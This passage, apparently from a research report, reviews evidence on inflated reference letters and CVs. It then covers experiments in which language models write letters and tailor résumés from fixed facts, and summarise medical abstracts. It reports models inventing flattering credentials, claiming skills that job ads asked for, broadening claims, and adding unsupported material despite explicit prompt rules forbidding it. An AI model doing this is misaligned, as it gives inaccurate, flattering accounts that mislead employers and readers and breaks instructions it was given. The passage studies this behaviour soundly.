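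Stearns attributes inflated letters to competition for college places and a change in how teachers saw themselves, from judges of their students to mentors. Stearns rejects a popular explanation, fear of lawsuits, as the origin because relevant legal cases appeared only well after the inflation had begun. A 1974 US law gave students the right to see their letters unless they waived it, and letters are more candid when students do waive it, but the praise was already growing by then. Stearns's own explanation is more speculative, because chronology can rule a cause out more easily than it can confirm one.

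Referees may also see inflation as a kindness. The philosopher Sissela Bok described the usual assumption that extra praise "helps someone, while injuring no one in particular". It injures the candidates whose referees were honest, but the referee who inflates will probably never meet them.

The normal amount of praise in a reference letter also varies by country. According to the appendix to *Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations*, Dutt's team found that letters from outside the United States were much shorter and less enthusiastic than American ones. Stearns repeats an academic joke in which an American professor calls a student the most agile thinker of his generation, while a British one says the student's work compares favourably with that of some other students. The same model-written letter may therefore seem inflated to a British reader but ordinary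 to an American.

### What letters still predict

Admissions staff have little time to decode all this. The open letter *On the Use of Letters of Recommendation in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (Barron, Bezanson et al., 2024) describes doctoral programmes that receive hundreds of applications, each with three letters, for fewer than 20 offers. A handful of faculty may have to read more than 1,000 letters, in many of which "every student walks on water". The astronomers also say they have heard of many colleagues who now use language models to write such letters.

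Reference letters often reflect the referee more than the candidate. Barron and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Baxter and others, which found that two letters by the same writer about different applicants agreed more than two letters by different writers about the same applicant. *Letters of recommendation for the predoctoral internship* (2009) found that writers recommending applicants for psychology internships used positive and negative descriptions so uniformly that readers could not use them to tell applicants apart.

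Older research on reference forms, which ask for ratings instead of prose, found that the ratings were only weakly correlated with later performance. In 1968 Browning compared 2,221 reference ratings of newly hired teachers with the ratings their principals gave them after a year. The average correlation was 0.13. Ratings from previous supervisors had the highest correlation, 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in the principals' ratings. Calder's former head would therefore be the most useful person to ask, although even that rating would be a weak predictor of Calder's performance.

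*A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions*, by Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, is slightly more encouraging. It found that letters correlate weakly but positively with several measures of academic success and add some information about who will finish a degree. Finishing a degree depends heavily on persistence, which a supervisor may notice even if an exam doesn't measure it.

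A rare negative remark may be more informative than all the praise around it. *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) found that very few features of the letters predicted how students would do. However, non-positive comments were associated with finishing at the bottom of the class, and being called "the best" among peers was associated with election to an honour society. When letters describe nearly everyone as good, a reader learns most from those that depart from the usual wording in either direction. A model that produces only the usual wording would remove that information, even if it never stated a false fact.

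Hirtle and Kovner also found that strong endorsements carry information. Candidates whose referees recommended them specifically to a "top" department were more likely to get a first job at one of the top 20 departments and published more in leading journals within three years. The link persisted after the researchers accounted for field and university. Candidates also published more when their letters had a higher share of standout words, and less when they had a higher share of grindstone words. The connection with jobs may arise partly because employers believe the letters.

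Rothstein (2022), in *Qualitative information in undergraduate admissions*, isolated the effect of letters on application readers. The University of California, Berkeley, had 10,000 randomly chosen applications scored twice, once by readers who saw the letters and once by different readers who didn't. When a letter was one standard deviation stronger, the reader who saw it was 5.7 percentage points more likely to give the higher of the two scores. Letters evidently still influence decisions, though this comparison can't show whether those decisions are better as a result.

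### Praise for women and men

Evidence on gender is mixed. In the geoscience letters, Dutt and colleagues found that women were half as likely as men to receive an excellent letter rather than a good one. Bernstein and colleagues expected weaker letters for women in physics, where few faculty are female, and were surprised not to find them. Men did not receive more standout words than women. Male physicists used more grindstone words about women, but the difference was about one word per letter. The word "brilliant" appeared in nearly three times as many letters for female physicists as for male ones.

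Differences between letters could reflect real differences between candidates. Bernstein and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at 234 candidates who had letters from both men and women other than their main adviser. Men and women described the same candidates in similar ways. That makes it less likely that only male referees were underrating female candidates, but it doesn't rule out a bias they share with female referees.

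Economists' letters show a more consistent pattern. Hochleitner and colleagues classified the final paragraphs of 8,624 letters by whether they stressed ability, hard work, both or neither. Women were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to receive a letter stressing ability and 2 to 3 points more likely to receive one stressing hard work. Senior referees accounted for the pattern. In two experiments where recommenders chose between letters, there was no overall gap, but people with stereotyped or uninformed views about gender still chose fewer ability letters for women. They tended to underestimate how much such a letter would help a woman.

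Hirtle and Kovner likewise found that the share of grindstone words was nearly 10% higher in women's letters than in men's, with no difference in standout words. Women were also 8–15% less likely to receive a "top" recommendation, largely because they more often had female referees, who were less likely to give one to any candidate. Asian candidates were 25–40% less likely than white candidates to receive a top recommendation. In *Women in economics*, Baltrunaite, Casarico and Rizzica (2022) used Italian data to estimate that differences in how referees describe men and women explain about 5–8% of the gender gaps in later careers.

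Studies of medical recommendation letters differ on which gender is described more favorably. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* describes a study of 735 radiology applicants in which letters for women used more words for assertiveness and competence than letters for men. In a study of 332 surgical applicants, letters for men used more of these words, and letters for women contained more doubt raisers. *Why so Few, Still?* reports research in which a single doubt-raising sentence lowered readers' ratings of a candidate's competence, even when the rest of the letter was positive.

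These gaps are mostly in the kind of praise people receive. If one referee calls a woman hard-working and another calls a man gifted, both letters are favourable and both may err toward inflation. A test that scored model letters only as positive or negative would miss the difference between them.

### False claims in CVs

A CV contains fewer opinions than a reference letter and more entries that can be checked. *Assessing Intentional Resume Deception* (Henle, Dineen and Duffy, 2019) develops a survey measure of résumé fraud with three parts: fabrication, embellishment and omission. If Calder listed a degree she never took, that would be fabrication. Shortening "basic Spanish" to "Spanish" would be embellishment, and leaving out a school job she was dismissed from would be omission. Surveys can ask people what they intended, which records can't show, but they rely on dishonest applicants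 to answer honestly.

Applications to medical training programmes are convenient for checking CV claims, because applicants list their publications and databases hold most of the real ones. Sekas and Hutson (1995), in *Misrepresentation of Academic Accomplishments by Applicants for Gastroenterology Fellowships*, found misrepresented articles in the lists of 16 (30%) of the 53 applicants who claimed to have published articles. Such checks can count honest entries as misrepresentation, because a journal may decide not to publish an article listed as forthcoming, or a database may not cover a small journal.

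Konstantakos and colleagues (2007) checked publications listed by applicants for residencies in orthopaedic surgery and reported a misrepresentation rate of about one in five. They counted articles that did not exist, that the applicant had not written, or on which the applicant claimed too high a place in the author order. Moving from third author to first is a small change to a CV, but it usually brings much more credit.

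Would careless mistakes produce the same result? Suppose an applicant is really author number k out of n, and a slip puts the name in one of the other places at random. Then

chance that the slip promotes the applicant = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

For the third of five authors, the chance that a careless error moves them up is 2/4, so they should move up as often as down. The first author can only move down, and the last can only move up. The average chance across all positions is one half, so if applicants moved themselves up in, say, 18 of 20 errors, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

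The orthopaedic definition can't supply that comparison, because it counts promotions and ignores demotions. It therefore sets H, the first section's term for the number of errors that harm the subject, to zero, so the lean is +1 whatever the applicants did. Invented articles raise a similar difficulty, because the opposite mistake is forgetting a real article, and checking the listed articles can't reveal one that was left out. These studies show that false claims in an applicant's favour are fairly common, but not by how much they outnumber unfavourable ones, although carelessness would seldom create an article that doesn't exist.

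In *The Effect of Linkedin on Deception in Resumes*, Guillory and Hancock (2012) tested how a CV's visibility affects lying by having 119 participants write a traditional résumé, a private LinkedIn profile, or a public one. Participants deceived about equally often in all three. But those who wrote LinkedIn profiles lied less about their work experience and responsibilities, and more about their interests and hobbies, than those who wrote traditional résumés. Former colleagues can see a public profile and would recognise an invented job, whereas hardly anyone can disprove a made-up hobby, so the risk of exposure seems to have changed what participants lied about but not how often they lied.

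### Inflated opinions and inflated facts

Referees mostly inflate their judgements. No record can refute "an outstanding teacher", and a head who writes it about Calder may half believe it. Applicants sometimes inflate facts that a phone call or a database can check, such as a degree or a place in a list of authors. But a referee who ranks a student first in a class of 40 has stated a fact, and "led a team" on a CV is partly an opinion about what counts as leading. The studies of letters measured tone and vocabulary but didn't check whether each anecdote happened, so they don't show how often referees invent events.

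Referees do have a reason to include events. In a 1983 experiment, Knouse gave personnel managers versions of a recommendation letter with and without specific examples. The managers were more willing to hire the candidate when the letter contained examples, and the examples also reduced the damage from an unfavourable statement. A referee who knows Calder can describe something that happened at the science club. A language model that has only the five facts about her may instead write that the club won a regional prize, supporting an opinion nobody could check with a false claim. If models do this often, they combine the praise of the reference letter with the kind of falsehood that people put in CVs.

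Barron and colleagues propose a remedy that would shift admissions from opinions toward facts. Students would submit samples of their work, such as computer code or a poster, and a mentor would confirm in no more than 1,000 characters what the student had contributed. Such a statement has little room for superlatives, and a reader can compare it with the work. Requesting one would also be a useful test for language models, because a model that wasn't told who did the work would have to leave the contribution blank or invent it.

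The evidence on people makes it plausible that models learn to lean toward praise from the text they imitate, but people and models may inflate for different reasons. A referee wants the student to succeed and knows how readers will discount the letter, while an applicant wants the job and may fear that the employer will check. A model can imitate their writing without any of these concerns, so its false claims may be about different things. People who expect scrutiny shift their lies to things that nobody can verify, as the participants on LinkedIn did. If a model is only filling gaps with typical details, it should be about as likely to invent a prize that anyone could look up as a hobby that nobody could check.

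## Experiments in which models write letters and résumés from known facts

Since 2023, several teams have run fixed-record experiments in which a model wrote reference letters from short biographies or rewrote a résumé to suit a job advertisement. The models added a great deal that was not in the material they were given. It is less clear how strongly these additions lean toward praise, because most of the researchers looked for flattering errors and would have missed many errors of other kinds.

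### Letters written from biographies

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, tested whether models write differently about men and women. They used Wikipedia biographies of people in ten occupations, including actors, comedians, chefs and writers. From each biography they took two random paragraphs, changed the name and switched the pronouns where necessary, which gave them equal numbers of men and women with matching life stories. They told the model that it was a "prestigious" member of the subject's profession and asked it to write a recommendation letter based on the biography. ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 Turbo model) wrote 6,028 letters. The researchers kept 4,228 letters from Alpaca, a small open model, after discarding its empty, repetitive and off-topic outputs.

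To find unsupported claims, Wan and colleagues used an entailment classifier, a program that checks whether one text follows from another. They gave it the whole biography and one sentence of the letter at a time, and counted the sentence as hallucinated if it didn't follow from the biography. Three more classifiers sorted sentences by tone (positive or not), by formality, and by whether they were "agentic", meaning that they presented the person as leading and taking the initiative. The researchers could then test whether the unsupported sentences were more positive than the letter as a whole.

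That is very close to a test of the direction of error, although one has to read the results for women backwards. The researchers were looking for inventions that favoured men, so they tested opposite hypotheses for the two sexes. For men, the hypothesis was that unsupported sentences score higher than the whole letter, and for women that they score lower. Each test gave a one-sided p-value, which is the probability of getting a difference at least that far in the predicted direction if there were really no difference. A value near 0 supports the prediction. A value near 1 means that the difference went strongly the other way, because

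p for the opposite hypothesis = 1 − p

| Model and measure | Men: p for "higher than the whole letter" | Women: p for "lower than the whole letter" | Implied direction for both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, positive tone | 8.28 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 | Higher |
| ChatGPT, formality | 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.00 | Higher |
| ChatGPT, agency | 1.00 | 3.05 × 10⁻¹² | Lower |
| Alpaca, positive tone | 6.05 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.99 | Higher |
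| Alpaca, formality | 1.00 | 4.20 × 10⁻¹⁸⁰ | Lower |
| Alpaca, agency | 1.00 | 4.28 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Lower |

In ChatGPT's letters about women, the p-value for positive tone is 1.00, rounded from at least 0.995, so the p-value for the opposite hypothesis is at most about 0.005. Alpaca's p-value for that opposite hypothesis is about 0.01. So in both models, the unsupported sentences were more positive than the whole letter for women as well as for men.

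The last column of the table is an inference from the p-values. Wan and colleagues instead take the results as evidence that hallucination amplifies gender bias. But men's and women's letters shifted in the same direction on every measure, so showing amplification would require comparing the sizes of the shifts. Their comparison of complete letters is better evidence of gender bias, since men's letters scored higher than women's on all three measures.

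The p-values also don't show how large the shift in tone was, and with thousands of letters even a small shift can be significant. The whole letter is an awkward yardstick too, because it includes the unsupported sentences. If u is the share of sentences that are unsupported, then

(positive share of unsupported sentences) − (positive share of whole letter) = (1 − u) × (positive share of unsupported sentences − positive share of supported sentences)

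If four-fifths of a letter is unsupported, this comparison shows only a fifth of the real contrast between its supported and unsupported sentences.

### Praise or invented fact?

A more serious objection is that no biography can entail a sentence like "I recommend her without hesitation". Every reference letter needs such sentences, and they are usually the warmest in it. The supported sentences mostly repeat career facts, such as where the person trained, and many of those are neutral. An honest letter that invented no events would therefore produce the same result, with "unsupported" sentences more positive than the letter as a whole.

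The examples in the paper suggest that this happened often. One unsupported passage calls a woman "a true joy to be around", and another praises a man's "natural comedic talent". A real referee would be entitled to these opinions, but the referee here is fictional and never formed them.

Another sample letter by ChatGPT includes a factual claim, that the imaginary referee first met an actress when she was 19 and starring in her first major film role. The prompt had asked the model to play a prestigious actor, so it was partly following instructions. But if a real actor signed that letter without having met her at 19, the claim would be false and would make the recommendation more persuasive.

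Wan and colleagues also ran a smaller test of 120 letters in which ChatGPT received only a name, sex, age and occupation. The letter they print recommends Joseph, a 60-year-old writer. The referee claims to have worked with him for over 15 years and says he meets deadlines and communicates well with international clients. An employer could check all of these claims, and they all count in Joseph's favour. One letter can't show how often this happens, and the researchers didn't count checkable claims separately from praise.

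The code and data are public, so someone could sort the unsupported sentences into recommendations, opinions and checkable events, then see whether the events are mostly flattering or unflattering. A skew among the events alone would be much better evidence that the genre affects what models invent and not just how warmly they write.

### Later studies of letters

Later researchers have mostly studied gender. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) found larger gender gaps in agentic language in model-written reference letters than in human ones, but it did not measure invented claims. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, asked ChatGPT-5 for 30 pairs of letters for would-be orthopaedic surgeons, changing only the name and pronouns within each pair. They found only small differences in wording between the letters for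 men and those for women.

The letters that Mao and colleagues studied scored about 97 for positive tone on a scale from 1 to 99, for both men and women. Positive words made up nearly 7% of the text and negative words about 0.1%. In a letter of around 300 words, that is about 21 positive words, with one negative word in every three or four letters. Mao and colleagues did not check the letters for unsupported claims, so their results show that the letters were very favourable, but not whether any false claims in them tended to flatter.

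A small study from West Virginia University, *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation* (Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues, 2025), addresses more directly whether praise depends on the candidate. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote a letter for each of seven applicants for training in family medicine, using the qualifications in the applicant's personal statement. Eight faculty members then rated these letters alongside two human-written letters per applicant, without knowing that a model had written any of them.

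| Average rating of letters (1–5) | Weaker applicants | Stronger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Human referees | 2.85 | 3.63 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 4.17 | 4.13 |

The human letters were better for stronger applicants, while the model's letters were about equally good for everyone. Snedegar and colleagues mention inflated qualifications as one possible reason, but they did not check whether the letters were accurate. They had asked the raters to judge the quality of the letter, not the candidate, so the model may have written equally polished letters about applicants of differing strength. It also worked from personal statements, in which applicants present their strengths, so it could write a very flattering letter without inventing anything.

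Letters like these probably reach real selection committees. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications* reports that AI-detection software flagged 5.6% of letters in 2022–23 and 17.6% in 2024–25. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so many of the 2022–23 cases may be false alarms, but that would not explain the increase.

The largest recent experiment used cover letters, in which applicants recommend themselves. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven models each wrote letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, for a total of 5,500 letters. The CVs and advertisements were real, but the researchers matched them, so no candidate had applied for the job in question. The prompt told each model to check every detail against the CV and to leave out anything uncertain.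 The experiment was a good opportunity to measure how often models invent claims, but Pagan and colleagues were studying which letters other models prefer and never tested whether the models followed these instructions.

The experiments did measure tone, and on a scale from −1 to 1 the average was about 0.996 for each of the eleven models. The formula behind this score pushes any long and mostly favourable text toward 1, so it exaggerates how glowing the letters were. A second measure on the same scale, based on the pleasantness of individual words, averaged only 0.266. Letters with no false claims could produce both averages.

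Some indirect evidence suggests that models wrote differently about weaker candidates. When a candidate's CV matched the job well, the letter's content was slightly closer to the CV than to the advertisement, but when the match was poorer, it was closer to the advertisement. This shift occurred in all eleven models. Pagan and colleagues suggest that the models compensate for a weak CV by echoing the employer's language. The models could be claiming skills the candidate lacks, but they could equally be expressing the candidate's interest in learning them, as in "I would welcome the chance to learn your payroll system".

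Nine of the models also scored the applications from 1 to 10. On the CV alone, the better-matched candidates averaged 4.20 and the others 1.95. On the letter alone, the averages were 6.05 and 4.16. A poorly matched candidate's letter therefore scored about as high as a well-matched candidate's CV. If letters can raise scores this much without a false claim, tone and selection are enough to mislead a reader, or at least an automated one.

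### Rewriting résumés

A résumé makes a better fixed-record experiment than a letter, because it has little room for opinion and no imaginary referee. The early measures were crude, however. *ResumeFlow* (2024), a tool that rewrites a résumé for a given job, includes a check for hallucination that compares the words in the old and new versions:

overlap = (words in both versions) / (words in the shorter version)

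A low overlap with the original résumé, together with a close match to the advertisement, suggests that the model made up much of the new one. But the overlap can miss an exaggeration. If the only change to the résumé of Ruth Calder, the invented chemistry teacher, is that "basic Spanish" becomes "Spanish", the new version overstates her ability, but the overlap is still 1 because every word in it is also in the old version. A low overlap also doesn't show whether the errors flatter the applicant, since an invented failure would lower it as much as an invented success.

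Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, checked individual claims. The experiment used ten invented résumés. Each had a sheet listing every fact in it and an absence list of plausible qualifications the candidate lacked, such as a particular certificate or a level of a language. The experiment paired each résumé with two job advertisements. The candidate met about 75% of the requirements in one and about 45% in the other. Every advertisement also contained a planted requirement, a plausible skill or credential missing from the résumé.

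Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each résumé for each advertisement three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 10 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 180 runs. In the baseline condition, the prompt neither encouraged nor forbade invention. The second condition added strict factual rules to the prompt, and the third added a human reviewer. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each rewritten résumé with the fact sheet and the absence list. Takano chose a judge from a different company because models tend to favour their own output.

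Under the baseline prompt, 58 of 60 résumés (96.7%) had at least one unsupported claim, and the average résumé had 6.80. The 60 résumés in the review condition came from the same prompt and averaged 6.88 unsupported claims before review. The next table gives the counts for those 60, with examples from Calder's case.

| Category | How it might look in Calder's résumé | Before review | After review |
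|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | A made-up email address | 6 | 0 |
| Item from the absence list | A safety certificate she never took | 47 | 14 |
| Dropped qualifier | "Spanish" instead of "basic Spanish" | 22 | 10 |
| Altered claim | "Led science enrichment across the school" instead of "ran a science club" | 94 | 34 |
| New unsupported claim | "Raised participation in science" | 244 | 111 |

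The judge was fairly reliable. It was right about whether a résumé contained any unsupported claim for 18 of the 20 résumés sampled. The difficult cases were mild embellishments, so the counts of altered and new claims are the least certain.

Takano had left names and contact details out of the résumés for privacy. In 6 of the 60 baseline résumés, the model invented identity details, which was the rarest kind of invention. These details contrast with the other inventions because a fictional name doesn't flatter anybody. Genre conventions would predict them if the pressure to fill a gap were separate from the pressure to impress.

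Dropped qualifiers were not much more common, but they are worth watching because they add no words, so a reader looking for strange additions would miss them. The qualifiers that mattered included "basic", "prototype" and "consecutive". Deleting "prototype" from a description of a software project, for example, makes a trial version sound like a finished product.

Candidates with two professions seem to have been especially likely to have their claims altered. Four of the ten résumés combined two fields, each pair further apart than the last. In 12 rewritten versions of each résumé, Takano counted changes to the role or scope of the candidate's work. He found 12 for a designer who also did web development, 13 for a recruiter who also worked in marketing, 23 for a graphic designer who also managed technology programmes, and 36 for a German lawyer who also worked in localization, the adaptation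 of products for other countries. The model rewrote some of the lawyer's legal practice as leadership of localization programmes. There was only one résumé at each distance, so other differences between the four may explain the increase.

All of these candidates are fictional and have no history beyond the record, so nothing unsupported that the model adds can turn out to be true. Real candidates often leave things out of their résumés. *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking* (2026) describes a tool that searches a person's older résumés and career records for experience missing from the current version. If Calder were real and had forgotten to list the safety certificate, a model that added it would have been right, but only by luck. The share of additions that are false is therefore probably somewhat lower for real people.

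### Tools and skills named in the advertisement

In about 47% of the baseline cases that Takano could measure, the rewritten résumé implied that the candidate met the planted requirement. This happened most often when the requirement was close to the candidate's real experience. For example, the model turned marketing work into experience of "employer branding", which means promoting a company to potential recruits. This is less outrageous than inventing a degree, and a candidate who skimmed the new résumé might well accept it.

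Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, found a similar pattern with software tools. They had three models rewrite 25 invented résumés from 14 industries, using five job advertisements they had designed to provoke errors. Most of the advertisements asked for experience with particular cloud services, the computing systems that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out. They then ran four automatic checks on each job in each résumé.

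| Model, without safeguards | Errors per résumé | Cloud services new to the job | Tools that did not yet exist | Changed employer or job title | Lost bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2.48 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.36 | 106 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.44 | 88 | 19 | 4 | 0 |

Cloud services that were not part of the original job accounted for 79–89% of the detected errors. In one test, the rewritten version replaced two Amazon data tools that the candidate had used, Glue and Athena, with two Microsoft tools. In another, GPT-4o-mini added seven Microsoft terms and four Amazon terms to a job that had involved only Google's services. There were also anachronisms. One new résumé credited a bank analyst whose job ended in 2019 with a technique that came into use around 2022.

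Whether such a swap flatters the candidate depends on the reader. Expertise in Microsoft's tools is no better in general than expertise in Amazon's, but the false résumé looks better than the true one to an employer who has advertised for Microsoft skills. It also hides the candidate's real Amazon skills, so the same error would harm an application to a company that uses Amazon's tools.

These figures do not show how often ordinary résumés contain errors, because the advertisements were designed to elicit errors and most of them occurred in a minority of résumés. The high share of cloud services is also partly due to what the software could recognise. Its check for cloud services used a list of 257 names, while its check for fabrication covered only employers and job titles. An invented 90% improvement in speed or a false certificate would have passed all four checks.

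### Lost achievements

Models can also damage a résumé by leaving things out. Indukuri and Agrawal describe models that cut jobs with eight bullet points to four or five and replaced the most distinctive achievements with phrases such as "Maintained and optimized production systems". They suggest that the models treat brevity as a sign of quality, and so shorten a text when asked to improve it.

This is the clearest unflattering error in any of these studies, but it is hard to say how common it is. The researchers' automatic check flagged a job only if it lost more than one bullet point, and it flagged none in the unprotected runs in the table. The average job started with between four and five bullet points, so a model could remove a fifth of the candidate's achievements without being flagged. The check would also miss a model that kept every bullet point but made each one vaguer.

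Takano measured losses more directly by having the judge mark each original fact as kept or dropped. The baseline résumés kept 97.6% of the facts, so they dropped far too few to offset nearly seven unsupported claims per résumé. But dropping a fact can help the candidate. Calder's résumé, for example, would improve if the model dropped the four months she spent in an unsuccessful job. The published figure doesn't separate facts that helped the candidate from facts that didn't.

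### Rules in the prompt and human reviewers

Takano told the model not to add unsupported material, strengthen qualifiers, reinterpret one field as another or cover up gaps. These rules reduced unsupported claims from 6.80 to 0.92 per résumé. The model stopped inventing identities and dropping qualifiers, and the share of planted requirements it claimed to meet fell to about 5%. Half of the résumés still had at least one unsupported claim. Most of the remaining unsupported claims added new material, which the rules had explicitly forbidden.

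Indukuri and Agrawal gave GPT-4.1-nano prompt rules and set it to make its least random choices, and their software found no errors in 25 résumés. The difference from Takano's result probably has more to do with the measurement than with the rules, since Takano's judge counted any unsupported claim, while the software looked for a few specific kinds. Their full system, which adds automatic checks and a second model as a critic, left between 0.04 and 0.24 detected errors per résumé. However, it removes foreign cloud services with the same program that later counts them, so the count for that category has to be zero. They acknowledge this and cite as better evidence the 50–95% drop in errors of time, which a separate program measured.

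Pagan and colleagues told the models that wrote their 5,500 cover letters to leave out anything uncertain. But half of Takano's résumés broke stricter rules, so we shouldn't assume that the letters were accurate.

Human review had different strengths. The reviewer, who also wrote the study, compared each résumé with the fact sheet in a fixed order, starting with numbers and credentials. Review removed every invented identity and reduced the planted requirements to 1 case in 57. But it left an average of 2.82 unsupported claims per résumé, and 75% of résumés still had at least one. The reviewer missed nearly half of the dropped qualifiers and nearly half of the new claims. One résumé had no errors before the review but contained one afterwards.

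A reviewer with more time or better software might do well. Takano recommends a display that links each sentence to its source and highlights missing qualifiers. Conditions may be worse in ordinary use. A recruiter who edits a candidate's résumé has no complete list of facts. The candidate knows the facts but has less reason to look for errors that help them, and may not think of "Spanish" as an error. Takano did not test the rules and the reviewer together. Because they fail in different places, that would be the natural next step.

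The rules also lowered the résumés' scores for fitting the job advertisement, which could discourage companies from using such rules. On a scale from 1 to 5, an automatic judge gave the baseline versions 4.88 and the versions written under the rules 4.55. Part of the baseline's advantage came from qualifications that the candidates didn't have.

The problem persisted in a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Takano gave it the baseline prompt once for each of the 20 pairs of résumé and advertisement. The model invented no identities and kept 99.8% of the original facts, but 18 of the 20 résumés (90%) had unsupported claims, with an average of 4.65 each. With only 20 outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

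### Could the scoring have found unflattering errors?

None of these studies reports separate counts of favourable and harmful false claims, which are needed to calculate the lean, but Takano's categories allow a rough estimate. Everything on the absence list is worth having, dropped qualifiers are limits on what a candidate can do or has done, and the definition of altered claims refers to inflation. These three categories are therefore favourable almost by design, and before review they contain 47 + 22 + 94 = 163 claims. The six invented identities are neutral. The remaining 244 are new unsupported claims, which could be favourable or harmful.

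If all 244 claims favoured the candidates, the lean would be +1. If they all harmed the candidates, it would be (163 − 244) / 407, or about −0.2. The published counts can't narrow that range. The lean is very likely close to +1, since a model seems unlikely to fill résumés with invented failures, and Takano describes the new claims as helping the résumés match the advertisements. But this is a judgement about the claims' probable content, which someone could check in an afternoon by reading all 244 and marking each as favourable, unfavourable or neutral.

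Like the studies of applicants' publication lists, the three "favourable" categories count only changes in the applicant's favour. A fair test would also count the opposite errors, such as listing a language the candidate speaks fluently as "basic" or reducing "led a team" to "worked in a team". These errors would be easy to check against the fact sheets.

Wan and colleagues' method is better at detecting a lean toward either praise or criticism. If ChatGPT had written that an actress was often late for rehearsals, the entailment classifier should have marked the sentence as unsupported and the tone classifier should have marked it as negative. The method found a lean toward praise, but it couldn't separate invented facts from praise. The résumé studies separate them quite well but mostly count inventions that flatter the candidate, so neither approach cleanly measures how far false claims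 lean toward flattery.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), an experiment on bias in automated hiring, used a model to write a realistic résumé for a fictional applicant to each of a set of jobs. The prompt forbade a "superstar" candidate and required too few years of experience, a missing skill and a most recent job in a different industry, so that scores would not bunch at the top of the scale. The researchers evidently expected that, without these instructions, the model would invent applicants who were too good. This precaution doesn't measure that tendency, but it also suggests that a single instruction can change whether the invented details flatter the applicant.

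### The genre or the advertisement

None of these experiments asked a model to write from the same facts in a genre where praise isn't expected, so they can't show that genre caused the false claims to lean toward flattery. The résumé studies also gave the model a job advertisement describing what the employer wanted, and the model may simply have been copying from it.

The baseline model was much more likely to falsely claim an individual item when the job advertisement asked for it. Each advertisement included one planted requirement for an item the candidate lacked, and the model claimed that item nearly half the time. The absence lists also included items that no advertisement mentioned, and all of those together produced only 0.35 false claims per résumé.

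Still, the advertisement doesn't explain all the false claims. A rate of 0.35 per résumé is about 20 false claims in the review condition, or more than two-fifths of the 47 items from the absence list. No employer in the experiment had asked for any of them. Indukuri and Agrawal had models rewrite the résumé of a software intern with no cloud experience for a job involving Google's services. The models added tools from Amazon as well as Google. Wan and colleagues' letters leaned toward praise without any advertisement, although much of that praise was opinion.

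The newer model's results are the best evidence that the two influences can be separated. Claude Fable 5 claimed the planted requirement in only 2 of 19 measurable cases, compared with about 47% for the older model. Unsupported claims fell much less, from 6.80 per résumé to 4.65. A model can evidently become much less likely to claim a planted requirement while still embellishing most of the résumés it writes. Some of the remaining claims may match other things the advertisement asked for, and it would help to know how many.

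The advertisement may also be part of how the genre works. A résumé is supposed to present someone as suitable for a job, and the advertisement defines "suitable". On this view, the genre makes the additions favourable and the advertisement determines their content. That would explain why a model replaces Amazon's tools with Microsoft's when neither is better in itself. The results are equally consistent with a model that repeats whatever is prominent in its prompt.

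Takano's advertisements all asked for something the candidate lacked, so matching the advertisement and flattering the candidate nearly always led to the same false claim. An advertisement for someone less experienced would help to distinguish the two. Suppose Calder applies for a trainee post open only to people with at most two years' experience. A model that adapts the facts to the advertisement might shorten her eleven years at the school or leave them out, whereas a model that generally tends to make candidates look impressive would keep the eleven years and perhaps add a promotion.

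## Comparisons of model summaries and reports with their sources

Summaries work well for fixed-record experiments because the source limits what can go in the summary. Researchers can count both the claims that are weaker than in the source and those that are stronger. Most of the studies of letters and résumés did not include such a count.

### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts, 100 from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and 100 from journals with a wider scope, such as *Nature*. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts, and some of the models wrote another 600 summaries of full medical articles. Two coders marked a text as "generalized" if it contained at least one of the three kinds of broad conclusion introduced earlier, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third coder, who didn't know who or what had written each text, checked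 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two.

In one trial, the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it called the drug safe although the original conclusion hadn't mentioned safety.

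In one example of the change to the present tense, a study found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats of a particular type, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. A model can evidently overgeneralize a finding of no effect as easily as a favorable finding about a drug.

In one example of added advice, an abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for people who already had heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered". The change is small, since the abstract was already close to a recommendation.

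Peters and Chin-Yee also counted changes in the opposite direction. The table gives their combined figures for the four older models, each of which summarised all 200 abstracts in response to a simple request.

| Change between abstract and summary | Broadened | Narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity dropped, or added | 148 | 62 |
| Past tense to present, or the reverse | 117 | 47 |
| Description to advice, or the reverse | 19 | 30 |

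When the models dropped quantities or changed tense, the claims clearly tended to become broader. However, the models removed recommendations more often than they added them. A model writing a consulting report for a paying client, rather than a summary, might behave differently.

### Differences between models

For all the models together, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. The odds are

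odds = p / (1 − p)

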